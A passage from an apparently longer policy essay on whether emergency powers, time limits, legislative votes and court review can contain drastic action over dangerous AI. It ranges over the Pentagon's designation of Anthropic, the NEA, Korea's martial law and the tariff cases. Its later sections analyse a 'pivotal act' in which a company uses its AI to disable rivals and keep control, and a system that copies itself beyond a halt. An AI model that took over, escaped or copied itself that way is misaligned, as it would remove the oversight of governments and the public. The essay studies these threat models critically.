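Anthropic kept its limits, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of defence work. Hegseth had also threatened to compel the company to help the military. As Rozenshtein noted, the two measures are hard to reconcile, because the designation implies that the company is too dangerous for the military to use, while compelling its help implies that it is essential.

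Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts, with opposite results. In August a federal court in California held that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026), but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

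The two rulings do not strictly contradict each other, since they concern different statutes, but they suggest that a challenger has a better chance by attacking the government's motive than by disputing its forecast. Retaliation leaves evidence that judges are used to weighing, such as what officials said and when they said it. The claim that a company might one day tamper with a model that soldiers depend on is a prediction, and judges have usually left predictions about security to the executive, as the House of Lords did in *Liversidge v Anderson*. The majority's reasoning could also apply to every company that updates its models, because each can influence them.

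If courts treat a forecast of extinction in the same way, a government will seldom have to prove its forecast. Courts would not defer to a private actor, who would have to persuade a jury that the danger was real.

### Declaring an emergency

On 2 December 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate that AI "is a national emergency and demands immediate and bold action from Congress". The speech changed no law, and under the National Emergencies Act only the president can declare a national emergency. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, compared the speech to someone shouting in an office that they are bankrupt. No vote followed, and Sanders's bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence had not moved since going to committee in September. He plans to reintroduce it in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers.

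In Lazar and Wallace's terms, Sanders had announced a crisis rather than an emergency. In any case, he was asking Congress to pass a law, the ordinary route to authorisation.

A declaration by the president would unlock powers that Congress has placed in other statutes, but it would not by itself stop any AI system either. *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, 2026) notes that many of these powers are available only for particular kinds of emergency. The most general of the statutes, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, applies only to threats that come largely from abroad. It also does not let the president restrict "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, according to the Harvard Law Review essay.

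Presidents have come closer to using emergency declarations to build AI than to halt it. On his first day back in office, Trump declared in the White House's *Declaring a National Energy Emergency* (2025) that the country's energy supply was far too small for its needs. In April 2026 he relied on that declaration in the White House's *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act* (2026), which waived the Act's usual conditions on federal support for large energy projects. The determination does not mention AI, but ENR's *Trump Taps Defense Production Act to Address Grid Equipment, Energy Project Bottlenecks* cited datacentres as one reason electricity demand was rising. The determination initially came with no projects or funds, so its effect on construction was uncertain.

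Trump declared another emergency in August 2026, over foreign equipment in the electricity grid. The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026) cites AI and datacentres as reasons why the country depends more heavily on reliable power. But the order lets officials block purchases of foreign transformers, batteries and backup generators, which could easily slow datacentre construction. A July 2025 order to speed up federal permits was the measure aimed most directly at building datacentres faster, and it did not declare an emergency.

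### Britain, the European Union and California

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is the closest match for the laboratory head's warning. Ministers can make emergency regulations when an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare has happened or is "about to occur". The regulations can requisition or destroy property and ban specified activities. They must be urgently needed and proportionate, and they lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones. A British government convinced that a system in a British datacentre would escape in three weeks could probably use the Act to shut it down. No government has tried anything similar with AI, and ministers did not use these powers even during the COVID-19 pandemic.

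The European Union has a power written specifically for AI that does not depend on an emergency. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce this with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. The Act provides much of what Rozenshtein found missing in Washington, including published duties and review by the EU's courts. But it governs models on the European market, so it may not cover a laboratory that loses control of a system it has never released.

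American states have broad emergency powers that were not designed for AI. In California, the governor can proclaim an emergency when conditions put people in extreme peril, and the statute lists cyberterrorism as an example. The governor can then use all of the state's police power in the affected area and commandeer private property, for which the state must pay. These powers might be enough to close a laboratory in San Francisco for a while, but they would not extend to a copy of its model running in a Texas datacentre. The federal government might well object if it considered the model important to national defence.

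## Time limits, legislative votes and later review

British emergency regulations expire automatically, and California's legislature can end a governor's emergency by resolution. Someone who distrusts the emergency argument might accept it if the act expires soon, a legislature can stop it, and a court can later hold the actor liable for a mistake. Governments have tried all three safeguards, and they have worked best where somebody else could still stop the actor. An act that uses advanced AI might leave nobody able to do that.

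### Legislative votes

South Korea is the clearest recent case of a legislature ending an emergency. At about 10:30 pm on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television and accused the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, of anti-state activity. The army then banned all political activity by decree, including the Assembly's.

Under the constitution, the president must lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's 300 members demand it. Members hurried to the building, and some climbed the fence because police were blocking the gates. Soldiers broke in through windows while staff barricaded the doors with furniture. Just after 1 am, the 190 members who had reached the chamber, including 18 from Yoon's party, voted unanimously to end martial law. The troops withdrew, and at about 4:30 am Yoon agreed to lift martial law.

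The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December, on its second attempt, and the Constitutional Court unanimously removed him from office on 4 April 2025. In February 2026 a Seoul trial court convicted him of leading an insurrection and sentenced him to life in prison.

The Assembly needed only a simple majority to end martial law, and Yoon could not veto the decision. But this rule would not have worked if troops had kept the members out, as they did in May 1980, when the army extended martial law to the whole country and closed the Assembly before members could discuss ending it. The Constitutional Court credited the quick vote in 2024 partly to citizens who resisted and partly to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

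A president with armed drones at the doors would depend much less on how soldiers felt. A president whose AI systems could cut the live broadcast and jam members' phones might prevent them from gathering at all. The members knew about martial law only because Yoon had announced it, and a legislature can't vote to end a covert break-in it hasn't heard of.

#### Ackerman's escalator

A single vote can stop an emergency that the legislature opposes from the start, but it is less useful against one that a frightened majority supports and keeps renewing. To address this, the law professor Bruce Ackerman (2004), in *The Emergency Constitution*, proposed what he calls a supermajoritarian escalator, under which each extension needs a larger majority.

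| Stage of the emergency | Vote needed to continue | Opponents who could end it, out of 100 legislators |
|---|---|---|
| First one or two weeks | None | Not applicable |
| Next two or three months | Simple majority | 50 |
| Following two months | 60% | 41 |
| Following two months | 70% | 31 |
| After that | 80% | 21 |

A president who knows that he will soon need the opposition's votes has a reason to use his powers with restraint. Ackerman would also give the opposition a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, with immediate access to every document, so that it can judge whether to give its votes. After an emergency ends, the majority needed to declare a new one would fall only gradually, by the same steps. This would block the tactic, used in Egypt, of letting an emergency lapse and then declaring another.

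South Africa's constitution has a simpler version, which requires a 60 per cent vote for later extensions. The government avoided that vote during the COVID-19 pandemic by using a disaster law. Under that law, a minister could extend the state of disaster month by month, and it lasted two years.

David Cole, another law professor, had expected this kind of evasion. He pointed out in The New York Review of Books that President Bush already had emergency powers after September 2001 but also claimed war powers, which he used to justify wiretapping without warrants and indefinite detention. Cole also doubted that the escalator would bind Congress. Ackerman was willing to settle for an ordinary statute because the US Constitution is so difficult to amend, but a simple majority could repeal a statute as soon as it became inconvenient, if the president agreed.

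Vermeule (2006), in *Self-Defeating Proposals*, argues that Ackerman's diagnosis rules out his remedy. If panicked legislators give a president whatever he asks for, they may well repeal the escalator when he asks for that too. This objection is strong but not decisive, because a repeal would need a public vote, and some legislators who would quietly renew an emergency might not want to be seen removing the limits on it.

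The escalator also fits AI badly, because support for a halt might fall while the danger stayed the same. Ackerman expects 80 per cent support to last only if terrorists keep striking. That makes sense for terrorism, because everyone can see the attacks. But a halt that prevented an AI catastrophe would leave nothing to see, as in Slate's paradox. If renewal needed 80 per cent, 21 legislators in 100 could then end the halt by mistake.

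Ackerman did not design the scheme for such a case, since he assumed that the state would survive even a terrible terrorist attack. He wrote that unlimited power "may well be a plausible response when confronting an existential threat". This concedes too much for AI, because people disagree about whether the threat is existential. It might be better to stop the escalator at a 60 per cent majority as long as independent testers report a danger.

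### Time limits

A sunset clause ends a power on a fixed date unless somebody renews it. The USA PATRIOT Act shows what such clauses can do and how they fail. Congress passed the Act six weeks after the attacks of September 2001 and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 permanent. It repeatedly renewed the other two, which covered business records and wiretaps that follow a suspect between phones, along with a related power from 2004.

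For years most legislators voted to renew the business-records provision, section 215, without knowing that the government had secretly interpreted it as permission to collect records of nearly every phone call in the United States. Edward Snowden, an intelligence contractor, revealed this in June 2013. In May 2015 a federal appeals court held that section 215 had never authorised this bulk collection. The provision expired on 1 June, when the Senate could not agree on an extension. Congress restored it a day later without the bulk collection. In March 2020 all three remaining powers expired and Congress did not revive them, although the government could still use them in investigations it had already begun.

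So the expiry date eventually forced a change, but only after a leak gave legislators the facts. Deadlines are also easy to overlook when Congress puts an extension into a law it has to pass anyway. It extended the surveillance powers in a stopgap funding law in 2019, and did the same with the Defense Production Act in September 2026.

Trump's replacement tariffs had a firmer limit. After the Supreme Court struck down his emergency tariffs in February 2026, he imposed a 10 per cent tariff under a section of the Trade Act of 1974 that allows one for 150 days, a period only Congress can extend. Congress did not extend it, and the tariff ended in July. Bramwell (2026), in *Trump's Expired Tariffs Face Suit for $31 Billion in Refunds*, reports that two companies have since sued for refunds for everyone who paid. The limit ended this tariff, but Trump could still use other tariff laws to continue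 the policy.

*Permanent Emergency* (Johnson, 2026) describes the opposite case of Israel, which has been under a state of emergency since its founding in 1948. Its parliament can extend the emergency for no more than a year at a time, but it does so routinely, partly because some ordinary laws are valid only during an emergency. Johnson argues that constitutions specify how an emergency begins much more carefully than how it ends. Israel's example supports this, but also suggests that a legislature will keep renewing an emergency if too much else has come to depend on it.

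Poland's constitution allows an emergency to last 90 days and to be extended only once, by 60 days. Ackerman objects that such a limit ends the emergency regardless of circumstances, which invites the government to continue it illegally. This objection matters more for AI than for most dangers, because ending a halt on a fixed date could release a system that is still unsafe.

A time limit ends only the legal permission to act. It cannot restore a deleted model or recover a stolen copy. If a laboratory can wipe a competitor's system in an hour, a 30-day limit will restrain only what it does afterwards.

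### Review under the National Emergencies Act

In the early 1970s a Senate committee began studying the effects of ending an emergency President Truman had declared in 1950, and found that four emergencies were in force. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. The Act ended the old emergencies, made new ones lapse after a year unless the president renewed them, and let Congress end one at any time by a majority vote in both chambers. It also required each chamber to meet every six months to consider such a vote.

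The Supreme Court removed the most important of these checks in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a deportation case, when it held that Congress cannot overrule the executive by a vote the president cannot veto. A resolution to end an emergency now needs the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. If the president wants an emergency to continue, 34 of the 100 senators are therefore enough to sustain it indefinitely. Under Ackerman's scheme, 21 would eventually be enough to end it.

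More than 40 emergencies are in force, according to *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, a fact sheet from POGO, a government watchdog group. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) counted 16 resolutions to end an emergency, only one of which had become law. That resolution ended the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, about a month before President Biden had planned to end it himself. In 2019 both chambers voted twice to end the emergency that Trump had declared to pay for a border wall, and he vetoed both resolutions. A Senate committee held two of the six-monthly meetings in 1980, and Congress then largely forgot about them.

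The oldest emergency still in force dates from November 1979, when President Carter froze Iranian government property during the hostage crisis. By November 2025 presidents had renewed it 46 times. Each of 46 independent renewals would have to be about 98.5 per cent likely for an emergency to have even a 50 per cent chance of surviving them all, so it is hard to regard the renewals as real decisions. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists another emergency over Iran that lapsed for two months in 2018, apparently because the White House missed the renewal date.

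Most of these emergencies support sanctions on foreign governments and individuals, so the total exaggerates how much of American life is under emergency rule. But presidents have been using declarations more widely. Diamond (2026) found in *One Emergency After Another* that Trump, in the first year of his second term, issued about as many emergency orders outside the sanctions law as any earlier president this century had in four or eight years.

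Members of both parties have proposed that emergencies should end unless Congress approves them. A bill introduced in the U.S. Congress in 2025 would end an emergency after 20 session days unless Congress passed a law approving it. The *Article One Act* (Office of Rep. Roy, 2026) would also restrict further declarations if Congress had not approved the original one. Diamond expects that Trump would veto any such reform.

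#### The tariff ruling

Courts have been more successful at limiting what a president does in an emergency than at reviewing whether one exists. In February and April 2025, Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and the trade deficit, then imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president "regulate" imports during an emergency. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, on 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the power to regulate imports does not include the power to tax them.

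The ruling is good evidence that judges will sometimes stop a president in an emergency he cares about. But the justices based their decision on the meaning of a word, and did not decide whether drugs or trade deficits were really an emergency. The process was also slow. Lower courts ruled against the tariffs in 2025 but paused their decisions, so the government kept collecting the money until the Supreme Court ruled, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains.

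Congress had less effect. Nine days before the ruling, the House of Representatives voted to end the emergency behind the tariffs on Canada (*Relating to a national emergency by the President on February 1, 2025*, 2026), but Trump could have vetoed the resolution even if the Senate had agreed. In a part of his opinion that only two other justices joined, Chief Justice Roberts wrote that, on the government's reading, only "a veto-proof majority in Congress" could restrain the president (May and Myers, *Modern Administrative Law, 2026 Supplement*, 2026).

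Some scholars want judges to examine the emergency itself. *Manufactured Emergencies* (2020), an essay in the *Yale Law Journal*, proposes that courts stop deferring to officials when there is reason to believe they lied about a crisis or grossly exaggerated it. Diamond suggests that courts hold evidentiary hearings and order the government to disclose more documents. Both ideas would help against a president who invents an AI emergency to punish a company. They would help less with a sincere mistake, which is the more likely failure if the alarm comes from a faulty test. Judges would also need independent experts, because the developer and the government might be the only ones with access to the model.

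### Compensation and personal liability

A court can also make the government repay money it collected under an emergency measure. After the tariff ruling, the government owed importers about $166 billion, and by August 2026 it had repaid more than $115 billion. Rogelberg (2026), in *Despite Trump administration's efforts to limit tariff refunds*, reports that the government was resisting automatic refunds for all of the more than 330,000 importers and wanted to pay only those that had sued. Thousands of small importers were still waiting. Balls & Strikes' *The Supreme Court Blocked Trump's Tariffs* (2026) objects that shoppers who had paid higher prices got nothing.

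Refunds on this scale are a real remedy, but taxpayers fund them, so they put little pressure on the official who made the mistake. Ackerman's plan would similarly pay people detained in an emergency. Cole gives the rate as $500 a day for anyone not later convicted of a crime.

An AI law should probably not tie compensation to the outcome in this way. If a government had to pay a developer only when an alarm turned out to be false, it would have a reason to insist that every alarm was true and to destroy evidence that it wasn't. It would be better to pay the developer for the lost time regardless of the test results, unless the developer had broken a safety rule.

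Personal liability makes the person who decides bear the consequences. Yoon's life sentence is an extreme example, and future South Korean presidents will presumably remember it. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. United States* (2024) that former presidents are at least presumptively immune from prosecution for official acts, so a president who ordered an unlawful attack on a datacentre would have much less to fear. Gross's proposal that officials break the law openly and let the public judge them depends on those officials taking a real risk, as Lincoln did when he asked Congress to ratify his military orders in 1861.

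The laboratory head has no such immunity. Suppose that wiping the competitor's model would bring the laboratory $1.5 billion in extra business, and that it would owe $2 billion in damages if the alarm was false. With an 85 per cent chance of a false alarm, the expected damages are $1.7 billion, so the laboratory would lose $200 million on average. This liability would discourage a company that was using the danger as a pretext. Like the threat of prison in Gross's model, it would not deter a head who sincerely expected everyone to die, and a small company could not pay the damages anyway. Requiring laboratories to deposit money with an outside body in advance would solve the problem of payment, but it would still not deter a sincere head.

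### A halt that can be undone

Suppose a test suggests a half-trained model is about to become dangerous, and the government orders its developer to stop training for 30 days. The developer saves the model and keeps its chips, and the government takes no copy. If the alarm was false, training can resume from the same point. The developer will have lost a month, which could matter in a close race, but money can make up for much of that loss.

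Officials can stop the run first and ask for approval afterwards, so speed is a manageable problem here. South Korea's Assembly took about two and a half hours to vote. Ackerman would let a president act alone for at most a week while the legislature is sitting. Even if a vote took that long, three weeks of the halt would remain, and a court could hear the developer's challenge in that time too.

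Secrecy is a harder problem, because publishing the evidence might teach others how to build the dangerous system, but hiding it would leave legislators as ignorant as they were about section 215. Ackerman's opposition-led committees are a reasonable compromise if they have their own technical staff. Such a committee could have settled much of the dispute over the June 2026 order against Anthropic.

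The saved model also makes it easier to prove that the halt was necessary. Independent researchers could spend the month running a second test, like the one that made the alarm much more reliable in the earlier example. If the result was negative, the government would have good reason to end the halt early. However, the test could still miss a danger that would have appeared only later in training.

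The main risk is that a government could order a new 30-day halt every month until the developer failed, especially if officials disliked its owners. A law could prevent this by counting all halts of the same developer towards one limit and requiring a larger majority for each extension.

Even a private act could be partly reversible. If the laboratory head broke in and encrypted the competitor's model, then immediately gave the only key to a judge, the court could decide whether to restore it. The break-in would still be a crime, and a judge in another country might not want the responsibility. But encrypting the model, unlike wiping it, would leave the final decision to someone other than the laboratory. Neither the government's halt nor the encryption would be enough against a system that had already copied itself elsewhere.

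### An act that leaves one actor in control

Suppose a company uses its own AI to disable every other advanced AI project and to stop anyone from starting another. The company announces that it has prevented extinction and promises to give up control within a year. This is a pivotal act, and time limits, legislative votes and later review do little to constrain it.

A time limit would depend on the company's willingness to obey it. General Zia broke his promise of early elections, and the company would need even fewer supporters than he did to ignore the limit.

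A legislature could vote to end the company's control, but someone would have to carry out the vote. In Seoul, the decisive step was the armed men leaving the building. If AI systems guarded the datacentres and answered only to the company, there might be nobody whose hesitation could affect the outcome. The legislature might instead vote to ratify what the company had done, but that vote would mean little if members feared the company or had no other source of information.

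Courts would face the same difficulty. The government repaid most of the tariff money because officials obeyed the judges, but the threat of damages would not deter an actor who controlled the most valuable technology in the world and whom nobody could force to pay. Justice Gorsuch raised a milder version of this concern in the tariff case, writing that once a court reads a doubtful statute as granting the executive a power, that power "may prove almost impossible for Congress to retrieve" (quoted in Harvard Undergraduate Law Review's *Learning Resources, Inc v. Trump*). He was referring to the veto, which two-thirds of Congress can override, but no majority could end a monopoly on advanced AI if the owner refused to give it up.

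Secrecy and speed strengthen the company's position. It could prepare secretly for years and then finish within hours, before a court or legislature knew there was anything to stop. Afterwards it would hold most of the evidence, including whatever remained of its competitors' systems. Nobody could check whether the danger had been real, and the company could keep citing it as the reason it had to stay in charge.

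Someone who expects extinction could answer that life under an unaccountable company is better than death, which may be true if the alarm is correct. But if the alarm has only a 15 per cent chance of being correct, the company will most likely have taken permanent control to stop a danger that did not exist, and no later discovery could undo the mistake. If a renewable halt was possible, the company also could not claim that taking control was its last resort.

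The argument for taking control is strongest when no halt would work, for example because the dangerous project is hidden in a hostile country. Even then, later review would fail. The company taking control would need to share it beforehand, perhaps by dividing the keys to its systems among several governments so that neither the company nor any one government could use the systems alone. If this worked, the act would no longer leave a single actor in control.

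### When containment is plausible

The safeguards could plausibly contain an emergency act on AI if it met these conditions:

- **Reversal.** Someone other than the actor has the practical means to undo the act, such as a saved copy of the model or the key to it.
- **Default.** The act ends within weeks unless a separate body votes to continue it, and repeated acts count towards one limit.
- **Information.** Reviewers who include the actor's opponents learn of the act within days and can examine the evidence, in private if necessary.
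- **Enforcement.** The people and machines that would carry out a decision to stop obey the reviewers even if the actor objects.
- **Cost.** The actor cannot keep any commercial or political gain, and injured parties receive compensation without having to prove that the alarm was false.

The most important conditions are that the action can be reversed and that the law can be enforced against whoever took it, because the other conditions achieve little without them. Stop AI's blockade of OpenAI easily met both, since police could cut the chain and arrest anyone who resisted. A pivotal act that leaves one company in charge meets neither. The laboratory head's plan to wipe the competitor's model can't be reversed if no copy survives, but a court could still punish the company and forbid it to do the same again.

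Nearly all of these arrangements have to be in place before an emergency, because someone acting during one has little reason to create them. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act already provides some, including an early vote in Parliament and review by the courts. But ministers can keep making new regulations, and the Act lets them take or destroy property "with or without compensation". A law written for AI could close both gaps and require officials to save a copy of any model they shut down.
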